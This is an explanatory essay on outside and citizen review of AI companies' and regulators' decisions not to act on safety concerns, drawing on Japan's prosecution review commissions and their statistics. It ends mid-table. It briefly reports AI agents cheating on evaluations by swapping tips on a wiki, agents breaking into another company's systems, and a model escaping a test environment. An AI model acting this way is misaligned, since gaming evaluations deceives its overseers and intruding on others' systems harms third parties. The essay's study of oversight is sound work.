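# Lay and external review of AI developers' decisions not to act on safety concerns

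## Decisions not to act and why they are hard to check

Companies that build artificial intelligence regularly learn of actual or possible problems with their systems. For example, a user may describe plans for an attack to a chatbot, or a model may break out of its test environment. Someone at the company then decides what to do. A decision to take no further action on a known safety concern is a *non-action decision*. Regulators also make non-action decisions when they decline to investigate a company or to enforce a rule against it.

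Many of these decisions are final in practice because nobody outside the organisation looks at them. Which outsiders, if any, should review such decisions is an old question in criminal justice, where prosecutors routinely decide not to charge people. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (2020) describes Japan's unusual system, in which panels of 11 citizens, called Prosecution Review Commissions, can override a prosecutor's decision not to bring a case.

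### Three decisions in a company, one in a regulator

In the simplest decision not to act, staff look at an alert and close it. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, deactivated an account in June 2025 that its systems had flagged over gun violence, but did not alert the police. Eight months later, according to the authorities, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

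A company can also deal with a problem internally without disclosing it. For roughly two months in 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was evaluating used a largely dormant German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in the evaluations. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The company explained that it regarded the episode as a type of misalignment (a system's failure to follow human intentions) that it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such things. But when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, OpenAI followed an ordinary security-incident procedure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Much of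 the difference in handling therefore depended on how OpenAI's own staff classified each event.

Another such decision is continuing deployment, which means keeping a system in use or going ahead with a release despite a warning. One alleged example is OpenAI's release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, with that release. The group's founder said the law demands very little, since developers only have to adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest about it and not violate it. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have cleared them up before the release. The state attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing California's laws.

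Regulators can also decide not to act, by refusing to investigate or enforce. *X, X.AI face parallel UK probes over Grok* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, set out limits on its power over standalone chatbots on 3 February 2026. Ofcom was already investigating the social network X but, according to Digital Policy Alert, concluded that existing law did not let it investigate whether the chatbot Grok, as a standalone tool, created illegal images. On that reading of the law Ofcom had no real choice, and the privacy regulator opened a separate investigation the same day. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had more freedom when it declined to withdraw its approval of potentially dangerous animal drugs. The Harvard Law Review's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA* discusses the 2014 case in which a federal appeals court upheld that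 decision.

The line between action and inaction is less clear than these examples suggest. Independent researchers who studied the wiki inferred that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, the company acted on the agents but stayed silent about them. *Reviewing Reviewability* (Goldberg, 2016) makes the same complaint about American administrative law: neither "action" nor "inaction" has a strict definition, so a court can reach inconsistent results depending on how it describes the same conduct. In practice, reviewers can avoid this problem by naming the specific step the organisation did not take, such as a police referral (a company's report of a user to the police), a public disclosure or the withdrawal of a product.

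Some failures happen without anyone making a decision. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI both missed and failed to act on warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. A reviewer can reconsider a warning that somebody noticed and set aside, but catching warnings that nobody notices takes better monitoring.

### Why inaction draws less scrutiny

People outside a developer often don't know that it had a safety concern to decide on. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* points out that in most criminal justice systems, people seldom discuss or criticize decisions not to charge because the press and the public learn so little about them. The wiki affair was unusual because the agents left more than 15,000 edits on a public website, where outsiders could count them. An alert that a safety team closes on an internal dashboard leaves no public record.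 Asking the developer may not help. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

A decision to act is also easier to check because the company it targets will usually object. Ofcom must give any company it investigates a full opportunity to make representations, and if it provisionally finds a breach, the company can respond again before the final decision. The company therefore gets the evidence and a chance to reply, and it has a strong interest in finding Ofcom's mistakes. When Ofcom decides not to open an investigation, nobody is in that position. The people put at risk may be thousands of strangers, each in slightly more danger than before and possibly unaware of it.

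American courts have made this asymmetry a legal doctrine. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death had asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection that the agency had never approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal. It reasoned that an agency generally coerces nobody when it does nothing, so the liberty and property interests that courts usually protect are not at stake. When an agency does act, the action "provides a focus for judicial review", because a judge can at least ask whether the agency exceeded its powers. Congress can override the presumption by setting guidelines for enforcement. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but thought the presumption was a mistake. He would have let courts review refusals like any other agency action and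 defer to the agency when nothing suggested abuse. Three decades later, *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (Price, 2016) still described a presumptive bar on reviewing non-enforcement, along with severe limits on who may sue over government inaction.

Victims of a private company's inaction can sue once the harm has happened, as people in Tumbler Ridge have done. By then, the most a court can do about the original decision is order someone to pay damages.

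Even a reviewer with full authority needs written reasons to examine, and there may be none. Teslik (1975), in *Prosecutorial Discretion*, a bibliography for the US Justice Department, reported that in most American jurisdictions a junior prosecutor decided whether to charge, subject to cursory internal review. Decisions not to prosecute got even less attention, and offices rarely recorded the reasons for them. In 1961 Aubrey Cates, an Alabama appeals judge, had proposed that a prosecutor who declines a case should write a memorandum at the time and keep it on file. By the early 1970s the federal prosecutor's office in Washington, D.C. required its records to include reasons for every discretionary decision, as part of a new computer system for managing cases. The prisoners in *Heckler* had a written explanation from the FDA to argue about, but only because they had petitioned the agency,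 and a person who doesn't know about a decision can't petition over it.

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary disclosure framework, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Such reports let outsiders examine the incidents a company chose to disclose. To check that choice, they would also need a record of the incidents the company considered and left out.

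### Davis's argument

In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued that prosecutors have great power when they bring charges, but that their power to decline a case may be even greater, "because it is less protected against abuse" (quoted in *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial*). A prosecutor who drops a good case because the suspect is a friend doesn't have to persuade anyone, whereas one who charges an innocent person must still persuade a court, against a defence lawyer whose job is to expose the error.

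As Teslik summarises the book, Davis wanted officials to lose the discretion they did not need, and he wanted better ways to confine, structure and check the rest. He questioned whether American prosecutors needed so much room, pointing to West Germany, where prosecutors could decline a case only in rare instances. Charles Breitel made a respectable case for some discretion in 1960. He argued that strict enforcement of every rule by every official would make the criminal law "ordered but intolerable", and that one good use of discretion is to spare people whom a literal reading of the law would catch for no purpose.

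In court cases and academic studies, Teslik found relatively few allegations of the abuse that Davis feared. This is weak evidence that abuse was rare, because there would also be few allegations if nobody could see it. Direct observation is better evidence. Anthony Castberg studied a single prosecutor's office for a 1968 dissertation and found that party politics played a relatively minor role there and that prosecutors did not abandon cases indiscriminately. However, they generally explained their reasons to the judge, so Castberg was studying discretion that someone else was already watching.

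Corruption may be the wrong thing for reviewers to look for. John Kaplan, a law professor who had spent four years as a federal prosecutor, described colleagues who were very conscious of their personal "batting average" of convictions. A lawyer like that will pass over a difficult case without any bad motive. An employee at an AI company could face a similar pressure, knowing that people will notice a delayed release or an embarrassing disclosure right away, while the harm from staying quiet is only a possibility.

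### Missed cases and false alarms

A *missed case* is a decision not to act when action was warranted, and a *false alarm* is action taken when none was warranted. Guarding harder against missed cases usually causes more false alarms, because the available evidence rarely separates cases that warrant action cleanly from those that don't.

Suppose, for example, that a company has dropped 1,000 reports about users and that 20 of those reports deserved action. A cautious reviewer reopens the 50 most worrying and finds 10 of the 20, which leaves 10 missed cases and creates 40 false alarms. A bolder reviewer, working from the same files, reopens 200 and finds 16, which leaves 4 missed cases and creates 184 false alarms. The bolder reviewer finds 6 more cases but creates 144 more false alarms, or 24 for each extra case.

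Whether that is a good bargain depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a case warrants action, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed case is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for reopening a case is 1/25, or 4 per cent. This equals the share of good cases among the extra 150 that the bolder reviewer reopened. A ratio of 24 looks low for a possible mass shooting and far too high for a rude message.

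The formula also shows why honest people can disagree about the same file. A company bears much of the harm from a false alarm, such as lost customers or a postponed product, while much of the harm from a missed case falls on strangers. Its staff will therefore tend to set the threshold higher than the public would. An outside reviewer loses almost nothing from a false alarm, and so will tend to set it lower than the public would.

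Japanese prosecutors charge a suspect only when conviction is all but certain, and their conviction rate approaches 100 per cent. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* tentatively suggests that this caution may produce fewer wrongful convictions than bolder policies elsewhere. But it also means that many offenders whom other countries would charge and convict never face trial in Japan.

Reviewers can reduce both missed cases and false alarms only by having more information. A reviewer who can interview the staff involved, or read logs that the first decision-maker skipped, may find missed cases without reopening hundreds of harmless ones. A reviewer who applies a lower threshold to the same file will miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. A body that reviews only decisions not to act can turn inaction into action, but it cannot undo a false alarm that the company or regulator has already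 raised.

### Who could review, and with what power

The easiest reviewer to arrange is a second team inside the same organisation. It has access to the files, understands the systems, and can answer within hours when a threat is urgent, but it has the same employer as the team it reviews. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are the people who make money from the technology.

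Outside experts do not have that tie, but they can acquire a weaker one if they rely on the company for access. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety research groups, to review it. OpenAI set the terms. The review covered about a week of events and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the researchers had only a few days on site. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have to weigh how hard they press against the risk of losing access, which is entirely at the company's discretion.

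A court or regulator can have legal power to demand documents, and does not depend on an invitation. But it often lacks jurisdiction, as Ofcom did over Grok, or closeness to the work. The U.S. Supreme Court based *Heckler* partly on judges' distance from an agency's work. An agency that declines to enforce has weighed whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, and whether its money would do more good elsewhere, and the Court thought the agency far better equipped than judges to do so. An AI company could make the same argument about its own safety staff. The argument is good when the decision depended on expertise, but much weaker when the experts wanted to act and somebody else stopped them.

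The remaining candidates are lay people, meaning people with no professional role in the field, chosen by lot. They have no industry career or access to protect, and a company cannot easily build relationships with them because it doesn't know their names in advance. But the objection about expertise applies fully to them, and they will depend on somebody to explain the file.

These reviewers may have either of two powers when they disagree with the original decision. In *advisory review*, the reviewer recommends action, but the original decision-maker may reject the recommendation. An *override* is binding and replaces the decision not to act with action. Either power can be given to any kind of reviewer. For example, a company could give its internal safety team a veto over releases, and a legislature could limit a citizens' panel to advice. Until 2009, Japan's prosecution review commissions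 could only advise, and prosecutors frequently ignored them. Since then, a commission's decision has been binding on prosecutors if it finds twice that charges are proper.

The one real merit of advice is that a decision-maker who knows more can still correct a reviewer's error. However, the decision-maker can also ignore a reviewer who is right. Giving the reviewer the power to override the decision prevents this, but it also makes the reviewer's false alarms binding.

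### Why compare with prosecution

Prosecutors and AI safety staff both receive more reports than they can pursue, judge them on incomplete evidence and close most of them out of public view. Prosecution is a useful comparison because it has a long record, including decades in which Japanese citizens reviewed the closed files. Prosecutors resemble regulators even more closely, and in *Heckler* the U.S. Supreme Court likened an agency's refusal to enforce to a prosecutor's decision not to indict.

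Unlike a prosecutor, however, an AI company is not a public official. The Court left prosecutors alone partly because the Constitution entrusts the execution of the laws to the executive branch, and that reason does not protect a private company from review. But a prosecutor already owes the public a duty that a reviewer can enforce, while a company may have no general duty to report a dangerous user or publish an embarrassing test result. If so, a legislature or the company itself would first have to create an obligation for a reviewer to enforce.

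The other difference is in the consequences of an override. In Japan, an override puts a person on trial, which harms a defendant who turns out to be innocent. Overriding an AI company's decision might instead force it to publish an incident report or suspend a product, and a mistake would damage its finances and reputation but wouldn't threaten anyone's liberty. Forcing the company to refer a user to the police is closer to the Japanese case, because it exposes the user to a criminal investigation based on a conversation with a chatbot.

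## How Japan's citizen panels review decisions not to prosecute

In the 1930s, under a militarist government, Japanese prosecutors often charged their enemies and protected their allies. After the Second World War, the American-led Occupation wanted citizens to have some check on prosecutors. Its commander, General Douglas MacArthur, saw the grand jury as an important democratic institution, according to *Japan's Prosecutorial Review Commissions* (Fukurai, 2011). An American federal grand jury is a panel of citizens that must approve a serious charge before the case can go to trial.

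An Occupation officer, Captain Maniscalco, drafted a Japanese version of the grand jury. At least ten of 12 citizens would have had to agree to a charge before anyone stood trial for a crime carrying a year or more of confinement. Thomas Blakemore, an American colleague who had studied law in Tokyo, thought this forced a foreign system on Japan. His own proposal became the basis for the prosecution review commissions. Goodman (2013), in *Prosecution Review Commissions, the Public Interest, and the Rights of the Accused*, writes that the Occupation settled for the commissions because of Japanese objections to a grand jury.

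*Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* recounts that most prosecutors thought the commissions served their interests better than a grand jury. Maniscalco's draft would have made prosecutors seek citizens' consent for every serious charge, while the commissions would review only cases that prosecutors had dropped, and could only give advice about them. The compromise addressed only half of the abuse of the 1930s, because commissions could object when prosecutors protected friends, but only the courts could review charges that prosecutors brought against enemies.

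Article 1 of the *Law for the Inquest of Prosecution* (1948) gives the commissions' purpose as the proper and fair use of the power to prosecute, "by reflecting the popular will". The law required at least 200 commissions nationwide. According to The Japan Times' *Keeping an eye on prosecution* (2009), there were 201 until a reorganisation that year merged them into 165, though some sources still give the old number. The Courts of Japan's data book for 2026 lists 165, including six in Tokyo.

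### Who sits on a commission

A commission has 11 members, drawn by lot from the voters in its area, and 11 substitutes. They serve for six months. Five or six new members join every three months so that about half the panel always has some experience, according to Kariya City's guide to the system, *検察審査会制度について*. Oda (2014) reports in *検察審査会制度を問い直す*, a critical review of the system, that more than 500,000 people had served as members or substitutes by 2014.

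The 1948 law bars people who work in criminal justice, such as judges, prosecutors, police officers and lawyers, from serving, along with government ministers and mayors. Members must also step aside if they are related to the suspect or the victim, work for either, or have been witnesses in the case. Unlike in American jury selection, nobody questions candidates about their opinions. Service is compulsory, and the original law set a fine of up to 10,000 yen for members who stayed away without good reason.

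Even so, drawing members from the whole electorate doesn't guarantee a cross-section of it. Fukurai cites a preliminary study in which members were more likely to be men and to be in their 40s or 50s. He knew of no research on how many members came from Japan's ethnic minorities, who make up a sizeable share of criminal defendants. Attendance was also a problem, because a commission can't decide anything unless all 11 seats are filled, and members often couldn't get away from work. In 1975 the Japan Federation of Bar Associations proposed panels of 15, any 11 of whom could meet, but the legislature never adopted the idea.

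### How a review works

When prosecutors drop a case, the victim or anyone who lodged the original accusation can apply in writing to the local commission for a review. Goodman worries that a politician's opponents could exploit this process by claiming to be victims of a bribe and starting proceedings before several commissions at once. Under the law's wording, an opponent who lodged the original accusation can apply without being a victim.

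The law lets a commission take up a case on its own initiative by majority vote, although Fukurai writes that a review begins only after a complaint. Members must first find out about the case themselves, so this power is of little use against decisions that never reach the news.

The members work from the file investigators compiled. If they ask, the prosecutor must hand over more material or come to a meeting and explain the decision. They can also question the applicant and witnesses, ask a court to summon a witness who refuses to come, request reports from public and private organisations, and consult experts. Since the 2009 reform, they have been able to appoint a practising lawyer as *legal adviser* when they need legal help. The 1948 law gave the suspect no right to address the panel.

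Meetings are closed. Under the original law, a member who revealed the discussion, anyone's opinion or the vote count could be fined up to 10,000 yen, and a newspaper's editor and publisher could be fined up to twice as much for printing it. The commission sends its written finding, with reasons, to the chief prosecutor. A summary goes to the applicant and is posted on the commission's notice board for seven days. This secrecy protects members from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how well they understood the case. Fukurai thinks the penalties may discourage people from serving, and the bar federation opposed them when the government was preparing the reform. The commissions were also little known; in a 1990 government poll, 68.8 per cent of respondents had never heard of the system or its duties.

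### The three findings

A commission that agrees with the prosecutors finds *non-indictment proper*, which takes six of the 11 votes. If it disagrees, it can find *non-indictment improper*, which also takes six votes, or *indictment proper*, which takes eight. The prosecutors must reconsider the case after either finding against them, and it is then called a *returned case*.

"Non-indictment improper" and "indictment proper" differ in meaning as well as in the number of votes required. *資料１「検察審査会制度について」の説明*, a paper by the officials who prepared the reform, describes "indictment proper" as a clear statement that the case should go to trial. "Non-indictment improper" often means only that the investigation was inadequate and that prosecutors should complete it before deciding again.

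### From advice to an override

Under the 1948 law, the chief prosecutor had to consider the commission's finding but brought a charge only if he thought charging was right. Prosecutors usually stood by their original decision, which Goodman finds unsurprising because prosecutors in Japan decide cases collectively. The case went back to an office whose staff had already discussed it and agreed not to prosecute.

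Before the law changed, prosecutors could reject a commission's decision, as they did twice after the Akashi stampede. In July 2001, a crowd going to and from a fireworks display crushed 11 people to death, nine of them children, on a footbridge in Akashi. A city report found that the police, the city and a security firm had all had warning, because nearly 3,000 people had surged onto the same bridge seven months earlier. Prosecutors declined to charge the heads of the local police. A commission found "indictment proper" in 2004, and again in 2005 after the families reapplied, but the prosecutors refused both times. The families then waited for the law to change. In January 2010, a commission's decision compelled the prosecution of the former deputy chief of the local police station, the first time in modern Japan that a citizens' panel had forced a charge.

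The bar federation had asked for binding findings as early as 1975. The government took up the idea around 2000, as part of a wider reform that also put citizens beside judges in serious criminal trials. According to Fukurai, the Ministry of Justice wanted only "indictment proper" to be binding, while the Supreme Court suggested that a unanimous "non-indictment improper" should be binding too. The drafting panel chose "indictment proper" alone, and its chairman, Masahito Inouye, reported in *「考えられる検察審査会制度改正の概要について」の説明* (2003) that nobody on the panel had objected. This was sensible, since an order to investigate further is hard to enforce when prosecutors could interview one more witness and drop the case again.

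The legislature passed the reform in May 2004, and it took effect on 21 May 2009. The official flow chart, *刑事訴訟法等の一部を改正する法律について②*, shows what happens after a finding of "indictment proper". Prosecutors normally have three months to reconsider. If they decline again, or don't decide in time, the commission reviews the case a second time. At this stage it must consult a lawyer, and it must hear the prosecutor before requiring a charge. If at least eight members again vote to charge, their decision is binding; otherwise, the case ends.

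The override leads to a *mandatory prosecution*. Because the prosecutors have refused the case twice, a court appoints one or more private lawyers, called *designated attorneys*, to prosecute it instead. The bar federation recommends the candidates. The designated attorneys file the charge, present the case at trial and decide whether to appeal an acquittal. But Fukurai notes that they must leave instructing investigators to the regular prosecutors. A designated attorney who wants more evidence therefore depends on the office that refused the case.

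### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a hoist collapses on a building site and kills a roofer. Police suspect the site manager of negligence and send his case to prosecutors. In January the prosecutors decide not to charge him, because they doubt they can prove he knew the hoist was unsafe. The roofer's sister applies to the local commission in February. She writes that a workmate had warned the manager about the hoist.

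The members read the file, question the prosecutor and hear the workmate. They vote in April. If at least six accept the prosecutors' decision, the case ends, and the sister cannot apply again. If seven want a charge, they are one vote short of "indictment proper", but they can still find "non-indictment improper". The prosecutors then have to reconsider the case, and the workmate's evidence may persuade them to charge the manager. If it doesn't, the case ends, because no binding review follows this finding.

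If eight members want a charge, the prosecutors have until July to reconsider. They may decide to take the manager to an ordinary trial. If they refuse, the commission returns to the case, say in September. By then, everyone who voted in April has left. On the schedule Kariya City gives, six members left at the end of April and five at the end of July. The new members hear from the legal adviser and the prosecutor. If only seven vote for a charge this time, the case is over. If eight do, a designated attorney charges the manager, and a court decides whether he is guilty.

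An override is hard to get because it takes eight votes from each of two different panels. Suppose that 60 per cent of local voters would favour charging the manager, and that members vote independently. A panel of 11 would then reach eight votes about 30 per cent of the time, and two fresh panels in a row would both do so about 9 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of voters favoured a charge, the figures would be about 84 and 70 per cent. Real members influence one another, and the new members know what their predecessors decided, so the true odds will differ. Still, the rules protect a suspect fairly well when the public is divided, and much less when nearly everyone is angry with him.

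### What supporters and critics expected

Fukurai hoped the reform would expose powerful people to prosecution. In his account, Japanese prosecutors had long spared senior officials and other members of the elite, and had failed to punish police officers and prosecutors who mistreated suspects. Commissions had already examined the Minamata mercury poisonings, HIV-contaminated blood products, and political bribery, but they could only make recommendations. He argued that once commissions had binding power, a single complaint could bring the public's sense of fairness into such cases.

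Panel members are chosen by lot and have no government careers to protect, but they depend on the prosecutors' case file. If prosecutors protect a politician by investigating him half-heartedly, the evidence against him will look weak. The panel can call witnesses to fill some of the gaps, but 11 people serving for six months can hardly redo a bribery investigation.

Goodman, an American professor of Japanese law, worried about the people the commissions would put on trial. He argued that a grand jury can protect a suspect from a prosecutor, while a commission can only expose to prosecution a suspect the prosecutor has decided not to charge. Its members don't know how prosecutors have treated similar cases, and after a notorious accident they may feel that someone must be punished. Even an acquitted defendant has gone through a draining trial and may have lost his reputation and a lot of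 money. If the commission made a procedural mistake, he can't use it to get the charge dismissed before trial, because the court considers such objections only at the trial itself.

The compulsory hearing of the prosecutor partly addresses the point about similar cases, because the prosecutor can describe those cases to the members. The harm to an acquitted defendant is harder to address. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, a Japanese law firm, warned that the system would lose public confidence if many serious cases ended in acquittal. In June 2012 the justice minister, Makoto Taki, said the government had not thoroughly discussed how to make the procedure transparent, and that the system needed a review.

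Goodman wanted to keep the commissions but add a panel of legal experts, independent of prosecutors and politics, that would have to approve every mandatory prosecution. The panel would consider whether the evidence justified a charge and whether a prosecution would harm the national interest. The evidence test is a good idea because it could stop a hopeless case before it ruined anyone, although it would also return the final decision to lawyers. The national-interest test would be a mistake, because a well-connected suspect can nearly always find someone to argue that prosecuting him would hurt the country. The Occupation created the commissions to deal with that kind of favouritism.

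## Official figures on what the panels have changed

Commissions usually agree with prosecutors. In 2025 they completed reviews of 2,220 suspects and found "indictment proper" for two and "non-indictment improper" for 123, according to the Courts of Japan's data book for 2026. The data book counts suspects rather than cases, and the same person can appear more than once.

| Year | Suspects received | Reviews completed | Indictment proper | Non-indictment improper | Non-indictment proper | Other |
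|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 367 | 303 | 37 | 2 | 210 | 54 |
| 1970 | 2,470 | 2,157 | 20 | 127 | 1,500 | 510 |
| 1990 | 1,276 | 1,226 | 1 | 36 | 871 | 318 |
| 2000 | 1,880 | 1,949 | 3 | 105 | 1,468 | 373 |
| 2010 | 2,304 | 2,320 | 10 | 149 | 1,764 | 397 |
| 2020 | 2,141 | 1,742 | 11 | 104 | 1,400 | 227 |
| 2021 | 3,862 | 3,511 | 140 | 242 | 2,821 | 308 |
| 2022 | 4,086 | 4,405 | 30 | 137 | 2,555 | 1,683 |
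| 2023 | 2,735 | 2,482 | 5 | 69 | 2,153 | 255 |
| 2024 | 2,480 | 2,870 | 8 | 83 | 2,378 | 401 |
| 2025 | 2,196 | 2,220 | 2 | 123 | 1,844 | 251 |

"Other" covers reviews that a commission broke off, applications it rejected and transfers.

From 2020 to 2025, commissions found against prosecutors for 5.5 per cent of suspects, close to the rate of about 6 per cent since 1949. The long-run rate excludes a single mass complaint about political donations, which brought 41,354 suspects before one Tokyo commission in 1992 and 1993. The official figure includes that complaint and is 10 per cent.

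The binding power did not greatly increase applications either. Commissions received an average of 2,305 suspects a year from 2006 to 2008, and 2,304 in 2010, according to an earlier table from the courts. Prosecutors took in 785,317 suspects in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice, or more than 350 for each one who reached a commission.

Commissions now rarely open reviews on their own initiative. They did so in 466 of 2,470 reviews in 1970, but in only 26 of 2,196 in 2025. They have also stopped proposing improvements in how a prosecutors' office works, although the chief prosecutor has to report back on what he has done about each proposal. Commissions have made 545 proposals since 1949, but none from 2020 to 2025. This is a pity, because a proposal can address a pattern of bad decisions, while a review deals with one decision at a time.

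Mari Hirayama, a Japanese criminal justice scholar, noticed that commissions also reached their strongest finding, "indictment proper", less often after the reform. The yearly counts in Hirayama (平山, 2020), *検察審査会の強制起訴制度施行後11年と今後の展望を考える*, add up to 63 suspects with that finding in the seven years before the reform and 47 in the nine years from 2010 to 2018. Only 11 of those 47 came after 2014. Hirayama suspects that a run of acquittals may have made members hesitate, though she says it could be coincidence. Members may also take more care over a vote that can put someone on trial.

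### The jump in 2021

Findings of "indictment proper" rose from 11 in 2020 to 140 in 2021, and one scandal probably accounts for all of them. Before an election in 2019, the former justice minister Katsuyuki Kawai and his wife Anri, a candidate, handed out cash to local politicians and campaign workers in Hiroshima. Prosecutors secured convictions against the couple but did not indict any of the 100 recipients, on the grounds that they had been passive. Members of a Hiroshima citizens' group applied for a review.

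In December 2021 a Tokyo prosecution review commission found "indictment proper" for 35 of the people who had received cash from former justice minister Kawai, "non-indictment improper" for 46 and "non-indictment proper" for 19, according to Jiji Press' *検審、広島県議ら35人「起訴相当」 河井元法相から現金受領* (2022). The commission wanted charges against those who had held public office, taken at least 100,000 yen, kept the money and stayed in the job, and against others who had taken large sums. It wrote that letting everyone off risked obscuring how serious it was to take the money.

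The courts probably counted each suspect once for each of four complaints, since 140 is exactly four times 35. That would also explain 400 of the suspects commissions received, but the total rose by 1,721 that year and rose again in 2022. The 1,683 "other" results in 2022 suggest a second mass complaint that commissions mostly turned away.

Prosecutors then reversed their decision without a second review. In March 2022 they charged 34 of the 35, according to Jiji Press' *県議ら34人一転起訴 9人在宅、25人略式* (2022). They brought ordinary indictments against nine and sought fines for the other 25 through a summary procedure. At least two recipients, apparently from this group, contested the charges and lost. A judgment published by the Courts of Japan fined one of them 150,000 yen and ordered him to pay over the 300,000 yen he had received. The Hiroshima High Court (2024) dismissed the appeal of another,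 who had taken 700,000 yen in two payments. Both had argued that prosecutors abused their power by charging them.

This is the best evidence that the 2009 reform matters. The commission found missed cases, prosecutors acted on them, and the two judgments suggest that the evidence was good. Nobody can be sure that prosecutors acted because of the threat of an override, since they sometimes reversed their decisions under the old law too. But after the Akashi stampede they had refused to indict despite two findings of "indictment proper", and this time they could have lost control of the case if they refused a second time.

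### How often prosecutors change their minds

The Kawai case was unusually successful, since prosecutors stand by their original decision in most returned cases. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* reports that prosecutors charged about 7 per cent of returned suspects from 1949 to 2001 (1,144 of 15,990) and 22 per cent from 2002 to 2017. The article attributes the increase largely to growing concern for victims' rights.

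Most of the tripling is due to two linked political funding scandals. In a note to a later table of returned cases, Hirayama explains that 10,230 of the suspects whom prosecutors declined to charge came from the Sagawa and Kanemaru affairs, which both went through the same Tokyo commission in the 1990s. Without these suspects, prosecutors charged 1,144 of 5,760 before 2002, or 20 per cent, so the rise was from 20 to 22 per cent.

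Hirayama's table also splits the returned cases by the prosecutors' original reason for not charging. In a *suspended prosecution*, prosecutors think they have enough evidence but choose leniency, for example because the offence was minor. In the other large group, they think the evidence is insufficient. Each cell below gives the number of suspects charged after a commission returned their cases, out of all suspects whose cases were returned.

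| Year | All returned | Suspended prosecution | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 33 of 135 (24%) | 13 of 41 (32%) | 19 of 92 (21%) |
| 2002 | 41 of 112 (37%) | 16 of 38 (42%) | 23 of 65 (35%) |
| 2003 | 45 of 157 (29%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | 26 of 103 (25%) |
| 2004 | 37 of 141 (26%) | 9 of 32 (28%) | 27 of 91 (30%) |
| 2005 | 39 of 152 (26%) | 12 of 32 (38%) | 26 of 112 (23%) |
| 2006 | 49 of 146 (34%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 30 of 95 (32%) |
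| 2007 | 18 of 99 (18%) | 9 of 17 (53%) | 9 of 74 (12%) |
| 2008 | 35 of 151 (23%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 17 of 96 (18%) |
| 2009 | 36 of 140 (26%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 18 of 99 (18%) |
| 2010 | 28 of 159 (18%) | 16 of 61 (26%) | 12 of 92 (13%) |
| 2011 | 21 of 122 (17%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 14 of 86 (16%) |
| 2012 | 20 of 106 (19%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 9 of 66 (14%) |
| 2013 | 16 of 122 (13%) | 4 of 34 (12%) | 12 of 68 (18%) |
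| 2014 | 14 of 114 (12%) | 7 of 25 (28%) | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| 2015 | 20 of 121 (17%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 13 of 103 (13%) |
| 2016 | 13 of 66 (20%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 10 of 49 (20%) |
| 2017 | 5 of 85 (6%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 79 (4%) |
| 2018 | 21 of 84 (25%) | 5 of 14 (36%) | 16 of 67 (24%) |
| 2019 | 21 of 110 (19%) | 4 of 13 (31%) | 17 of 92 (18%) |
| 2020 | 24 of 102 (24%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | 15 of 84 (18%) |

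The share of returned suspects whom prosecutors charged fell after the panels gained binding power, from 27.6 per cent in 2002 to 2008 to 17.0 per cent in 2010 to 2020. It fell from 39 to 29 per cent for suspended prosecutions, and from 25 to 15 per cent where the evidence had seemed insufficient. Suspended prosecutions also became a smaller share of the total, but that accounts for only about one point of the roughly ten-point fall.

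Victims' rights explain the rates of the early 2000s better than those since. In 1999 prosecutors began telling victims why they had dropped a case, and in 2000 the legislature let close relatives of a dead victim apply for review. Rates were higher soon afterwards, which fits this explanation. But the rate fell after December 2008, when victims also gained the right to take part in trials.

Hirayama wondered whether acquittals in mandatory prosecutions had made prosecutors worry less about returned cases, which might explain the very low rate in 2017. She thought it was too early to say, because the rate recovered the next year. Acquittals cannot have started the decline, which was already under way in 2010, because the first acquittal came in 2012.

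The overall rate is also an insensitive measure of the binding power's effect. From 2010 to 2018, about one in 20 findings against prosecutors was "indictment proper", the only kind that can lead to an override, so prosecutors could have become much more responsive to that finding without changing the overall rate much. Hirayama's table stops in 2020, before the Kawai case.

A charge brought after a commission sends a case back to prosecutors can be wrong. In 1974 police arrested a nursery school teacher over a death and then released her. Prosecutors charged her after a commission objected, and a court acquitted her in 1985. Prosecutors appealed, an appeal court set the acquittal aside, and the case ended only in 1999, 25 years after her arrest. The commission's findings weren't binding at the time, but even an advisory finding can seriously harm an innocent person if prosecutors act on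 it and won't drop the case.

### The mandatory prosecutions

When prosecutors won't change their minds, a commission has to use its override. Hirayama lists the first nine mandatory prosecutions and adds a tenth in a postscript.

| Case | Defendants | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
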